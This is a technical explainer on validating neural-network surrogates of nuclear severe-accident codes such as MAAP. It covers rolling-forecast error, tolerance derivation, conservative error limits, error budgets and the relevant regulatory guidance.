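# How to validate learned surrogate models before operators rely on them

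## What learned surrogate models do and how operators would use them

A learned surrogate model is a fast program that imitates a slower simulator or a physical system. Engineers fit it to many examples of how the simulator or system behaves. They use surrogates in design studies, optimisation and risk analysis, where they need to repeat the same calculation thousands of times. Some researchers also propose using them in emergencies to forecast how a plant would respond to each action its operators could take. A wrong forecast could lead operators to take the wrong action, so they need good grounds for relying on it.

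Suppose a pressurised water reactor has lost the cooling water for its pumps and heat exchangers. The crew's severe accident management guidelines, the written instructions for an accident that is damaging the core, include three actions: feeding the steam generators with water from outside, lowering the pressure in the reactor coolant system, and injecting water into that system. The crew has to choose which actions to take and when, and would like to predict how the accident would develop over the next three days under each choice. If they can skip each action or start it at any of six times, they have 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 plans to compare.

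A physics code can simulate any one of these plans. Warren (2015) reports in *Learning from Fukushima* that the Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP), which the US Electric Power Research Institute maintains, runs faster than an accident unfolds, and emergency responders can use it during an event. The crew could therefore get one forecast in time, but getting all 343 would be difficult. If each run took ten minutes (an invented figure), one computer would need 57 hours for the whole set, and fifty computers would still need more than an hour. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* that real-time support for operators requires predictions far faster than a run of such a code, but they did not time MAAP, so the size of the gap is unknown. The gap may be wider for other codes. According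 to Nuclear Engineering International, the developers of severe-accident codes, including the widely used MELCOR, historically gave little thought to real-time running because they wrote for analysts rather than for control rooms.

### Training a surrogate on simulator runs

Giacomini and Díez (2026), in *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, treat a surrogate as a problem in approximating functions. The system turns inputs μ into outputs x(μ), and the surrogate S is a cheaper function with

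x(μ) ≈ S(μ).

The developer has to choose a numerical measure of the mismatch, which defines "≈", and the family of functions from which S comes. Here S will usually be a neural network, and the reference simulator is the slower program whose runs supply the examples.

The running example is Jeong and colleagues' surrogate of MAAP. The study covers one reactor type, the South Korean OPR1000, and one family of accidents, the total loss of component cooling water. The team chose these accidents because they had a high frequency of plant damage in a risk assessment. The data are 11,000 MAAP runs of 72 simulated hours each, which differ in which safety equipment works and when the operators act. The team set aside 1,100 runs for testing.

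At each time step the network takes in twenty numbers. Ten are continuous plant variables: four pressures (primary system, pressuriser, steam generator and containment), three water levels (reactor vessel, pressuriser and steam generator) and three temperatures (the cold and hot legs of the coolant loop, and the hottest point at the core exit). The team selected variables that a crew can observe from the main control room. The other ten are on/off signals. Seven record the state of equipment such as injection pumps and containment spray, and three record whether the operators have begun each of the guideline actions in the crew's dilemma above.

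The network forecasts only the ten continuous variables, one step ahead. Its input is a sliding window of the last k steps, with k set to 3, 10 or 30, and the team tried steps of 5, 15, 30 and 60 minutes. In the basic form of training, a program cuts the recorded runs into such windows, pairs each with the state that came next, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average squared error

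(1/T) Σ ‖y(t+1) − f_θ(x(t−k+1), …, x(t))‖²,

where x(t) is the full set of twenty numbers at step t, y(t+1) is the true next value of the ten continuous variables and f_θ is the network. Each window in this form of training holds true past values, so it teaches the network to make one good step from a correct starting point. A crew wants something else, namely several hundred steps in a row.

### A rolling forecast in three steps

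To get from one step to 72 hours, the surrogate has to run on its own output. This is a rolling forecast, or rollout. Take a window of three steps, 15 minutes apart, with the last measurement 2 hours 30 minutes into the accident:

| Time of the forecast state | What the input window holds |
|---|---|
| 2 h 45 min | measurements at 2:00, 2:15 and 2:30 |
| 3 h 00 min | measurements at 2:15 and 2:30, prediction for 2:45 |
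| 3 h 15 min | measurement at 2:30, predictions for 2:45 and 3:00 |

From the fourth step on, every pressure, level and temperature in the window is the surrogate's own prediction rather than a measurement. Jeong and colleagues concentrate on a window of ten and steps of 15 minutes. With these settings, the forecast starts from ten MAAP states covering the first 2 hours 15 minutes and then runs for 279 steps. After the first ten steps, all the continuous variables in the input are earlier predictions. A small error at hour three becomes part of the input for hour four, so a low one-step error is weak evidence that the forecast will be accurate at hour 70.

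At every step of the rollout, the program adds the true on/off signals for equipment and actions from MAAP's event log, rather than having the surrogate predict them. These signals include equipment failures that occur after the forecast starts and automatic starts triggered when a pressure or level reaches a set value. A crew in a real accident would know its own plan, but not when a pump would fail or when automatic systems would start, since those starts depend on the variables the crew is trying to forecast. The study therefore tests whether the surrogate can reproduce the plant's response when given the full timeline of equipment and actions, which is a narrower task than the crew's.

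### Screening, advice and control

How much that limitation matters depends on the use, and proposals for surrogates mix three uses that need quite different evidence.

In offline screening, an analyst runs the surrogate through many possible accidents, picks out the interesting or doubtful ones and repeats those with the full code. Jeong and colleagues give the example of dynamic probabilistic safety assessment, a form of risk analysis that follows tens of thousands of accident sequences as they branch. Nobody needs the answer immediately. A bad forecast wastes some analysis time if the full code exposes it, or leaves a gap in the risk study if nobody repeats that case. Jeong and colleagues assign their own surrogate to this use and say it is not a real-time decision-support tool.

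When a surrogate model is used to advise operators, they must act on the situation before anyone has time to check its forecast thoroughly. They can still compare the forecast with their instruments, training and written procedures, and can ignore it. Tests of the surrogate's accuracy cannot establish whether operators do this reliably under stress, because that depends on how people behave.

In automatic control, the forecast, or an action computed from it, goes to the equipment without a person deciding first. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* (2025) covers work toward this, including a model of core behaviour for a thorium-fuelled high-temperature reactor. Its developers trained the model on simulated accidents with different rates and durations of reactivity insertion (a change that pushes reactor power up), and intended it to guide autonomous control. A system labelled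 advisory can also amount to automatic control in practice, for example if it ranks the options and gives the crew only ten seconds to object.

Nuclear plants have not gone far beyond screening. In *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) survey digital twins, which are models that exchange data continuously with the plant they represent, and judge most of the nuclear work to be conceptual, fragmented or confined to non-nuclear test environments. Only a few projects have validated a twin in an operating reactor, including their own at Purdue University's research reactor. Their twin estimates the reactor's state and makes short-term forecasts in step with real operation, and its design also allows for recommending actions and for control. Conditions in a university research reactor are much milder than in a power plant with a damaged core. In power grids,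 where the failure of any one of thousands of lines or generators might overload others, much of the research is on fast models that sort the possible failures and pass the worst to a full calculation. Weather services are ahead of both. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a learned model in daily service since 2025, alongside its physics-based one.

### Earlier accident predictors and NAMAC

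Tools for predicting the course of an accident for operators predate the current generation of neural networks, and the first ones used the physics code itself. In the MAAP Accident Response System (MARS), separate logic modules gave a confidence level for each possible type of accident. A tracking module used that assessment to follow the accident, and continually tested it with the MAAP model and incoming plant data. *SGTR Assessment Using MARS* explains, for a steam generator tube rupture, how the system could make near-term predictions from the tracked state faster than real time. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, a later European project set out to investigate a tool that would check instrument signals, track the actions taken and estimate the time left before major events, with allowance for uncertainty. Such a time estimate is close to what the crew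 in the opening example would ask for.

Neural networks have been applied to this work since at least the 1990s. In *Intelligent Monitoring of a Complex, Non-Linear System using Artificial Neural Networks*, Weller (1997) designed an advisory system for reactor operators in which one set of networks diagnosed the fault and another predicted the plant's future condition. He also fed the predictions back in as inputs, as today's rolling forecasts do. The operator was to keep overall control.

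*Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes what is probably the most complete learned system of this kind in the nuclear literature. The system, NAMAC, is built around a simulator of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor, and divides the operator's problem into four parts. A diagnosis network uses three sodium temperatures to infer the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which the study assumes no sensor can measure. A second module lists the available actions. A prognosis network forecasts the highest fuel temperature that each action would lead to, in one calculation rather than step by step. The last module ranks the actions by their margin to a safety limit.

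In the demonstration, one of the reactor's two main sodium pumps lost half its speed over 50 seconds. The team had trained the networks on 1,024 simulated transients of 200 seconds, all with the same pump failure but with varying responses by the other pump. Ten seconds into the fault, NAMAC recommended raising the second pump to 150% of its normal speed at once. With no action, the simulated fuel temperature reached 698.8 °C, above the limit of 685 °C. With the recommended action, it peaked at 655.5 °C. NAMAC had forecast 664.1 °C, so its error of 8.6 °C was on the safe side.

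That is a good result, but the conditions were easy. Lin and colleagues stopped the simulator's clock while NAMAC computed, took sensor error to be negligible and assumed that everyone knew of the accident the moment it began. When they tried pump failures faster than those in the training data, NAMAC classed a significant share of unsafe outcomes as safe. For this test, they had switched off a checking module that recommends an emergency shutdown when the observed temperature departs too far from the forecast. Lee (2020) found a similar limit in a dissertation on the diagnosis part of NAMAC, *Development of the Machine Learning-based Safety Significant Factor Inference Model*. Lee's network inferred the fuel temperature to within 1% despite 5% random noise in the measurements. It also worked for pump conditions up to 20% outside its training range, but performed poorly further out.

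### Three links between the plant and the decision

In the NAMAC demonstration, the same simulation code, GOTHIC, generated the training data and stood in for the reactor. The test could therefore show how well the networks reproduced GOTHIC but not how well GOTHIC reproduces the reactor, a distinction that matters for every surrogate study. No operator took part in the test.

A forecast reaches a decision through a chain of three links, and any of them can fail. The surrogate has to match the simulator, the simulator has to match the plant, and the operator has to read the forecast for what it is worth. For the two links that concern numbers, write s for the surrogate's value, m for the simulator's and p for the plant's. Then

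s − p = (s − m) + (m − p).

The two errors may cancel or add up. Jeong and colleagues track whether the core-exit temperature crosses 1,477 K. Suppose that in an accident this temperature will peak at 1,490 K, but the simulator predicts 1,460 K and the surrogate predicts 1,430 K. In a test against the simulator, the surrogate would be judged correct because both predictions stay below 1,477 K, even though the real temperature exceeds it. An operator who sees 1,430 K would assume a margin of 47 K, when the forecast is 60 K too low.

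Verification means checking that a program meets its specification. For a surrogate, the specification might be that its predicted peak temperature stays within 30 K of the simulator's over a stated range of accidents. The check may use test runs or, for some networks, mathematical proof. It compares the surrogate with the simulator, which needs separate verification to show that it solves its equations correctly.

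Validation means checking that a model represents the real system well enough for a stated use. It needs evidence from the plant or from experiments, which is scarce for severe accidents. Fukushima Daiichi lost power so early that virtually no plant data exist for the first hours, and Warren describes how analysts have used MAAP to fill the gap. Because the record for those hours comes from the simulator, it cannot be used to test the simulator. Developers therefore use what plant data they have. *Benchmarking MARS (accident management software) with the Browns Ferry fire*, for example, reports a comparison with reactor pressure and water-level data from a fire at an American plant. Validity also depends on the use. The same surrogate may be valid for sorting accident sequences that an analyst will run again in full, but not for advising a crew. Machine-learning papers also use "validation"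 for the data that developers hold back to tune the network or decide when to stop training, so a low "validation error" in that sense involves no comparison with a plant.

A forecast is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out right, so that about ninety of a hundred 90% intervals contain the true value. (Engineers also speak of calibrating a simulator when they adjust its constants to fit measurements, which is a different activity.) An operator who sees only a predicted curve has to guess how far to trust it, and a well-calibrated interval removes some of that guesswork. But the calibration holds only for the kind of data used to set the interval's width. If developers set the width from the surrogate's errors against simulator runs, a 90% interval will contain what the simulator would have produced about nine times in ten, but it doesn't account for any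 difference between the simulator and the plant.

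## Setting the decision, the tolerable error and the evidence required

Validation is always for a stated use, so the first step is to write down that use specifically enough that a test could contradict it. "The surrogate supports operators during severe accidents" is too vague to test.

Even careful groups start out vague about what a model is for. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs a project called RegLab (International Regulatory Laboratory), in which regulators, plant operators and developers work through a hypothetical use of a new technology. NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the first group's case, in which AI would monitor real-time data from a large sample of sensors and detect departures from operational norms. The group wanted it to detect faults early, help manage changing plant risk, guide maintenance schedules and justify running the plant closer to its operating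 limits. These are four different uses. A missed anomaly may matter little if it only delays some maintenance by a week, but it could be serious if the plant is running closer to its limits because of the monitoring. A single accuracy figure is unlikely to be adequate for both uses.

In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advise developers to describe the intended use thoroughly. Their list covers what the AI is meant to provide, which functions fall to it and which to people, any new roles that result, how people interact with it and whether they can intervene. A testable statement also needs numbers. Jeong and colleagues do not offer their surrogate of the MAAP code to reactor crews, but a statement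 for that use might look like the following, in which all the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the statement | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The emergency director decides whether to send a team to line up water injection into the reactor coolant system |
| Forecast variable | The time at which the core-exit temperature first passes a set limit |
| How far ahead | Up to 6 hours |
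| Operating envelope | Total loss of component cooling water in an OPR1000 reactor, with the main instruments working |
| Inputs | The last ten sets of plant readings, the current state of the equipment and the crew's planned actions |
| If the forecast is wrong | Too late: the core overheats before water is available. Too early: a team enters a hazardous area sooner than it had to |
| If there is no forecast | The crew follows the written guidelines |

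Several of these entries change what the developers have to test. The director will act on a crossing time, and a surrogate with a small average temperature error over 72 hours may still be inaccurate at the moment of crossing. Six hours at 15 minutes a step is 24 steps rather than 279, so errors have far less time to build up. Narrowing the use in this way is a legitimate way to make validation easier, provided the display stops at six hours. Tests that feed in the true log of later equipment events, as the MAAP study did, would not test this use.

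### Grading the evidence by what depends on it

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard V&V 40 (2018) gives a method for deciding how much evidence a model needs. The standard covers computational models of medical devices, but little in the method is specific to medicine.

Developers start with the question to be answered and the model's role in answering it, which the standard calls the context of use. They then rate model influence, which is the weight the model's output carries in the decision relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the harm that would follow from a wrong decision. The standard combines these ratings into model risk, and a higher model risk requires more rigorous evidence. A model that contributes little to a serious decision can have the same model risk as one that is the only basis for a minor decision.

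V&V 40 divides the evidence into thirteen factors, including software quality, numerical error, model inputs, the comparison experiments, and how closely the tests resemble the intended use. For each factor, developers list possible activities from least to most rigorous and choose a level that suits the model risk. For resemblance to the intended use, the lowest level might be testing a few convenient cases, and the highest might be testing across the whole operating envelope.

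The standard does not supply an accuracy figure, and it leaves the ratings to judgement. The people who rate the model usually want it to pass, so someone independent should check their ratings. The factors suit physics-based models better than learned ones. For example, none of them concerns whether the training data cover the operating envelope, so the developer of a surrogate would have to add that. Kaizer, who reviews reactor safety models at the NRC and chairs ASME's subcommittee on AI, offers a framework meant for learned models in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*.

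Here is how the grading might come out for one and the same network in two uses.

| | Offline screening | Advice to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which accident sequences an analyst runs again in MAAP | When to line up injection |
| Model influence | Low for sequences the analyst reruns, high for those set aside | Medium if the crew has other evidence on timing, high if the forecast is the main reason for waiting |
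| Consequence of a wrong decision | A gap in a risk study | Core damage that earlier injection might have prevented or limited |
| Surrogate against simulator | Test runs from the same accident family, plus MAAP reruns of a random sample of the sequences set aside | Rolling forecasts across the whole operating envelope, with a separate limit on late crossing times |
| Simulator against plant | Whatever the risk study already requires of MAAP | Evidence on the timing of this event, and an allowance for MAAP's error |
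| People and procedures | An analyst who knows the surrogate's limits | Trials with operators, a runtime monitor and a fallback |

The uses in the offline column are riskier than they look. If the surrogate marks a sequence as harmless, nobody runs MAAP on it, so the surrogate is the only evidence for leaving it out. Running MAAP on a random sample of those sequences would reduce the decision's reliance on the surrogate with little extra computation.

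Developers can also lower the influence of an advisory surrogate by restricting what the crew may do with it. Suppose the crew may use a forecast to act earlier than the written guidelines require, but never later. If the forecast is too optimistic, they will then do roughly what they would have done under the guidelines alone. However, they can no longer use a reassuring forecast to free people for other urgent work, which might be a large part of why they wanted the surrogate. The restriction also doesn't help when the crew must choose between two different actions, because there may be no "earlier" option to fall back on.

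### Deriving a tolerance from the decision

The tolerance is the largest error at which the operator's decision would still be acceptable, so developers should be able to calculate it from the decision. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Lining up injection takes 45 minutes, and the surrogate forecasts that the temperature will cross its limit in 120. Write F for the forecast time to the crossing, A for the time the action takes, and e for how much earlier than forecast the real crossing comes. If the team starts at once, the time to spare is

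M = F − A − e = 75 − e minutes.

| Real crossing, minutes from now | Earlier than forecast by (e) | Time to spare (M) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 75 |
| 60 | 60 | 15 |
| 45 | 75 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | −5 |

The tolerable error here would be 75 minutes if the director decided instantly and the water worked the moment it arrived, but neither is likely. An error of 80 minutes would leave the operator 5 minutes short even then. If the decision takes 10 minutes and the water takes another 20 to stop the temperature rising, the tolerable error falls to 45 minutes.

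The surrogate cannot have all of that, because the simulator's own error comes out of the same allowance. If MAAP might place the crossing 25 minutes too late, the surrogate is left with 20. The 15-minute step takes another bite: a program that reports the first step above the limit can be up to 15 minutes late even when its predicted curve is perfect. A tolerance of 75 minutes has now shrunk to 5. (The last loss is easy to avoid. The program can report the last step below the limit instead, which errs on the early side.)

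Adding up the worst cases like this is pessimistic, since the errors will rarely all reach their maximum at once and in the same direction. If developers know how each error is distributed, they can combine the distributions to get a less pessimistic figure. However, they rarely know the distribution of the error between a severe-accident code's predictions and a real accident.

The tolerance also changes from one forecast to the next, and it shrinks while the crew waits. Before any deductions, the allowance is 75 minutes when the forecast crossing is 120 minutes away, but only 15 minutes when it is 60 minutes away. A director who hears "120 minutes" and knows that the job takes 45 might reasonably spend the first 75 on something else, which would leave no allowance for a late forecast. So the statement of intended use ought to include a rule for when to act, such as starting to line up injection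 as soon as the forecast time to crossing is A + b or less. As long as the crew follows that rule, the buffer b is the tolerance before deductions. With b at 60 minutes, the crew starts when the forecast crossing is 105 minutes away. The plant's owner can therefore choose the tolerance to some extent, but a buffer large enough to allow for larger errors also sends people out more often when they could have waited. The buffer gives no protection if the surrogate forecasts no crossing at all, so the requirement has to count a missed crossing as a separate failure.

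Most studies report errors in the forecast variable itself, and converting these into minutes takes one more piece of information. If the real temperature runs δ kelvin above the forecast and is rising at r kelvin a minute, it reaches the limit about

e ≈ δ / r

minutes early. An error of 30 K costs 15 minutes when the temperature is rising at 2 K a minute, and an hour when it is rising at 0.5 K a minute. A criterion stated in kelvin, like those in the MAAP surrogate study, therefore means different things in fast and slow accidents. Slow accidents give the crew longer to act, but they also turn a small temperature error into a large timing error.

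Licensing engineers already use margins in this way to decide how much imprecision a model may have. For accident calculations that support a licence, the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) calls for the combined uncertainty of the code and its application to be smaller than the design margin of the relevant safety parameter.

### Why unsafe errors need a tighter limit

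A forecast that puts the crossing too late is non-conservative, because it makes the situation look safer than it is. The usual measures of accuracy count late and early errors equally. Suppose two surrogates are each tested on ten scenarios. The first places the crossing 20 minutes early in all ten. The second places it 10 minutes early in nine and 110 minutes late in the tenth. Both have a mean absolute error of 20 minutes, but in the example above, a crew relying on the second would have lost the core in the tenth scenario.

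How much tighter the limit should be follows from the costs. Suppose a forecast gives the director grounds to hold off. Let c be the cost of lining up injection when it was not yet needed, H the harm if the crossing comes before the water is ready, and p the probability that the forecast is late by more than the tolerance. Waiting carries an expected harm of pH, and starting now costs c. The director should wait only if

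p < c / H.

If overheating the core is a thousand times worse than a needless line-up, the surrogate should exceed its tolerance on the unsafe side in fewer than one case in a thousand. Demonstrating this would take about 3,000 test scenarios without a failure. Nobody can measure the harm of core damage exactly, but people whose estimates differ by a factor of three would still agree that one failure in ten is far too many.

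Errors on the safe side also need a limit, though it can be looser. A surrogate that always forecasts an imminent crossing never makes a non-conservative error, but crews would soon ignore it. A complete requirement, again with illustrative numbers, might be that across the operating envelope the surrogate places the crossing more than 20 minutes late, or misses it, in fewer than one scenario in a thousand, and more than 60 minutes early in fewer than one in ten.

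Whether it is safer to predict a crossing time too early or too late depends on the decision. An early prediction is conservative for a crew deciding when to line up injection. But if the crew is deciding whether to keep repairing a cooling pump, an early prediction may lead them to abandon a repair they had time to finish. Developers have to work out the safer direction of error for each decision in the statement of intended use, and a surrogate that serves several decisions may need tight limits on both early and late errors.

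Nuclear regulation has long treated the two directions of error differently. For loss-of-coolant accidents, NRC reviewers accept either a realistic calculation with an estimate of its uncertainty or one whose results are demonstrably conservative. It is hard to make a learned model demonstrably conservative. An engineer can bias a physics code by choosing pessimistic inputs and assumptions, but training a network to minimise average squared error penalises early and late errors equally. Its developers could penalise crossings forecast too late more heavily in training, or subtract a fixed allowance from every forecast time, but they would then have to test whether the bias holds in the accidents that matter.

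### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Very little of this is legally required. In the United States, the binding regulations in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations require a plant's safety analysis report to analyse how its systems would perform in accidents, including how the emergency cooling would perform after a loss of coolant. Regulatory Guide 1.203 describes an acceptable way to develop and test the models behind such analyses. The NRC notice that announced it, *Regulatory Guide* (2006), presents it as guidance and limits it to accidents within the design basis, which are those the designers had to show the plant could withstand. The core-damage accidents that MAAP simulates are outside the design basis.

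The process is still worth borrowing. Developers specify the plant type, the event and a "figure of merit", the quantity that the safety limit applies to. Experts rank the physical phenomena by their effect on that quantity. Developers then assemble experiments on the important phenomena, check that results from small test rigs carry over to a full-sized plant, and quantify the uncertainty. *The Digital Implementation of the Evaluation Model Development and Assessment Process* (Gosdin, 2025) lists much the same tasks for a software version.

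The NRC's companion text for its reviewers, which is also voluntary, adds two rules that suit surrogates well. Developers must run all the tests on a frozen version of the model, because even small changes can have unintended effects. This matters for any network they later retrain. They must also compare predictions with every important measured variable, so that errors that cancel out are not mistaken for accuracy. Other parts fit badly. Reviewers expect a manual that sets out the model's physical equations and the approximations that complete them, but a neural network has no such equations or approximations to document.

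The guide also grades the work it requires, with a section on when developers may do less. The staff added this section after industry representatives objected to the burden of the full process for small changes to approved methods. An NRC advisory committee agreed with that approach in a 2002 letter.

In October 2024 the NRC published an assessment by the Southwest Research Institute of how well the agency's rules and guides cover the use of AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the assessors found potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides. Of their eight categories, "special computations" covers surrogates most directly. In that category, they judged the guidance generally insufficient for evaluating calculations made with AI. The regulations mostly leave the method of calculation open, but the rules on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness call for physics-based models.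 Using a learned surrogate alone for those calculations would seem to conflict with a binding rule.

The NRC's later steps have stopped short of new rules. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) recommends guidance on testing for rare events and on documenting computations and predictions. The group ranked new rulemaking among the least preferred of nine ways to proceed. It also found that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers have difficulty telling whether an application is complete. The agency then carried out a tabletop study of machine learning for monitoring equipment and presented a draft report in March 2026, according to its *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. A web page dated 5 November 2026 gives the NRC's view that the existing framework is generally sufficient, though clarification may help in some areas. That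 view is compatible with the gaps found in 71 guides, since the assessors examined more than 500, but it gives the developer of an operator aid little specific guidance to follow.

International standards bind only where a law, a regulator or a contract invokes them. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires each safety function to have an integrity level with a target failure rate. For a function that a plant rarely calls on, the lowest level allows failure in up to one in ten demands, and the highest in fewer than one in ten thousand. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any level above the lowest. A surrogate that only advises operators may have no integrity level, but it would need one if the plant's safety case relied on its forecast being right.

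The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers the wider subject of AI and functional safety. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect a safety function, from AI that can make the decision automatically to AI so well separated that it has no effect. It also addresses whether existing safety methods can cover the technology. As a technical report, it provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to follow it.

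Aviation guidance is further along. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second edition of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the learned component will operate and to show that the training and test data represent them. These conditions are close to the operating envelope in the statement above. The concept paper is also guidance. In November 2025, EASA released draft specifications on trustworthy AI for comment as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

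For advice in a nuclear control room, the closest document is a set of principles that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published in September 2024. The regulators stress that the principles are neither requirements nor guidance. They sort uses of AI by the significance of a failure and by the AI's autonomy, two factors similar to consequence and influence in V&V 40. They discuss, as an example, an AI that helps operators make decisions. No specific standard covers it, so the regulators would expect the plant to find the closest existing standards, work out where they do not fit, and deal with the remaining risk by other means.

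Where a failure could be serious, much depends on whether somebody can verify the AI's output before acting on it. The obvious way to check the surrogate is to run the chosen plan through MAAP itself. A run, assumed earlier to take ten minutes, fits easily into the 75 minutes of the worked example. But when the forecast crossing is only 60 minutes away, the run uses up most of the 15 minutes to spare, and the crew may in practice have to act on the surrogate's output without checking it.

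The three regulators also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. They would put more trust in the surrounding design, such as conventional software that limits what the AI can output. This may be too pessimistic for a surrogate, because its developers can count how often it departs from the simulator over a known set of scenarios. But they cannot turn that count into a probability of failure in a real accident, which also depends on the simulator's errors and on which accidents happen.

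British law sets a goal and leaves the method to the operator, who must show in a safety case that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) concludes that this framework suits AI, after trials of two proposals for machine learning on image data revealed no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position, and that there are still few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear sites. A developer in Britain therefore has more freedom in arguing the case for a surrogate than one working under a prescriptive rule, but must justify every number in it.

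The RegLab exercise comes closest to a rehearsal of such an argument. Its first cycle ran from August to October 2025, according to NEA (2025), and the report came out in 2026. The participants wrote a mock safety, security, safeguards and environmental case for the sensor-monitoring system and examined it over two workshops. Their main conclusion, according to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, was that being able to explain the AI's output is not enough where the safety stakes are high, and that independent layers of protection remain essential. They also wanted quantified justifications that an auditor could check, and data that represent the conditions of use.

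Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports the participants' more practical suggestions. Tight boundaries should keep the AI within the conditions it was trained on. For high-stakes decisions, a physics model or a layer of fixed rules could check its output, or the AI could serve as a second opinion beside conventional analysis. The participants insisted most on diverse and redundant barriers when discussing the aim of running the plant closer to its limits, which supports treating that aim as a separate use.

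The exercise has no regulatory force. NEA's *International RegLab Project* says the process is not a faster route through regulation or an endorsement of any technology. The report recommends, among other things, standards for verifying and validating AI, expectations for how developers state uncertainty, and clearer limits on where plants may use AI. NEA planned three further cycles for 2026 and 2027, including one on AI in operational support.

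## Checking the simulator and building the test scenarios

Even a surrogate that reproduced MAAP perfectly in every accident would have all of MAAP's forecasting errors. The worked example in the last section allowed 25 minutes for MAAP's error in predicting when the core-exit temperature crosses its limit, but that figure was invented. To replace it with a real one, analysts have to split the total error into parts they can measure separately.

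### An error budget for one forecast

Let u be the inputs that analysts give the code, such as the heat the fuel still produces and the size of a leak, and let u* be their true values in the accident. The code's output is m(u), and M(u) is the answer it would give if it solved its own equations exactly. With s and p for the surrogate's and the plant's values, as before, the total error is

s − p = [s − m(u)] + [m(u) − M(u)] + [M(u) − M(u*)] + [M(u*) − p].

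From left to right, the brackets are the surrogate's error, the numerical error in the code, the effect of wrong inputs, and the model discrepancy. The discrepancy is the systematic difference between the code and reality that remains even when the inputs are right and the arithmetic is exact, because the code's equations simplify the physics.

Each part needs its own evidence. Developers measure the surrogate's error on simulator runs kept out of training. Analysts can estimate the numerical error by repeating a run with shorter time steps or a finer mesh and checking how much the answer changes. To estimate the effect of uncertain inputs, they draw many plausible sets of values, run the code on each and look at the spread of the results. They can estimate the discrepancy only from measurements in a plant or an experiment.

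The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan published the standard treatment of discrepancy in 2001. They wrote a measurement z, made under conditions x, as

z = ρ m(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where θ stands for constants in the code whose best values are unknown, ρ is a scale factor (often set to 1), ε is measurement error and δ(x) is the discrepancy. They treated δ as an unknown smooth function and estimated it together with θ. Its uncertainty is small near existing measurements and grows away from them.

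θ and δ are hard to separate because a change in one can offset a change in the other. If a code simulates heat removal as too fast, an analyst can match a small experiment either by lowering a heat-transfer constant in θ or by adding a correction δ to the output. Both fit the experiment, but they may give different forecasts for a full-sized core. Measurements from the late phase of core-damage accidents are scarce, so estimates of δ for that phase rely largely on judgement. Comparing the code with a second one, such as MELCOR, helps a little because a large difference shows that at least one is wrong, but close agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. Jeong and colleagues did not compare their results with MELCOR, plant data or large-scale experiments, so their study measures only the first bracket.

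Here is an illustrative budget for the crossing time, in minutes. Bias is the average error, and spread is the standard deviation around it.

| Source of error | Bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 3 late | 4 |
| Numerical error in the code | 0 | 2 |
| Uncertain inputs | 0 | 8 |
| Model discrepancy | 10 late | 4 |
| Combined, if the spreads are independent | 13 late | 10 |

The biases add up because they shift every forecast in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so their spreads combine by root sum of squares, √(4² + 2² + 8² + 4²) = 10. The limit from the last section, one unsafe failure in a thousand, corresponds to 3.1 standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. The allowance is therefore 13 + 3.1 × 10 = 44 minutes, just within the decision's 45-minute tolerance.

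That result assumes the errors are independent. Two errors with spreads a and b and correlation r have a combined spread of √(a² + b² + 2rab). If the input error and the discrepancy had a correlation of 0.5, the overall spread would rise to 11.5 and the allowance to 49 minutes, which is too much. This correlation could easily arise if analysts had adjusted the inputs to make the code match an experiment. The surrogate's error may also grow when the inputs are unusual, because there are fewer training data there. In the worst case, all four errors would be perfectly correlated, the spreads would add up to 18, and the allowance would be 69 minutes.

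Developers who know a bias well can subtract it from every forecast and then allow only for the uncertainty of the correction. If they know only that the discrepancy could be up to 10 minutes in either direction, they have to count the full 10 minutes on the late side. The factor of 3.1 is also doubtful, because nobody has the data to check the shape of a severe-accident code's error distribution out to errors as rare as one case in a thousand.

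The budget is still useful for deciding where to focus effort. Halving the surrogate's spread would save about 2 minutes here, while measuring and removing the discrepancy bias could save up to 10. Past a certain point, a better experiment helps more than further training.

### A twin compared with a real reactor

Theos and colleagues could measure more of this chain because their digital twin represents a working reactor at Purdue University. They placed more than 60 gold foils around the edge of the core and used the radioactivity the foils picked up to calculate the neutron flux, a measure of how many neutrons pass through each spot. They then compared these flux values with those from a physics simulation and from a neural-network surrogate of that simulation. Other tests covered temperature and power.

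| Quantity | Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron flux | Surrogate against simulation, whole field | 3.62% |
| Neutron flux | Simulation against gold foils | 6.75% |
| Neutron flux | Surrogate against gold foils | 17.81% |
| Power | Simplified physics equations against plant records | 6.89% |
| Pool temperature | Simulation against experiment | 1.37% |
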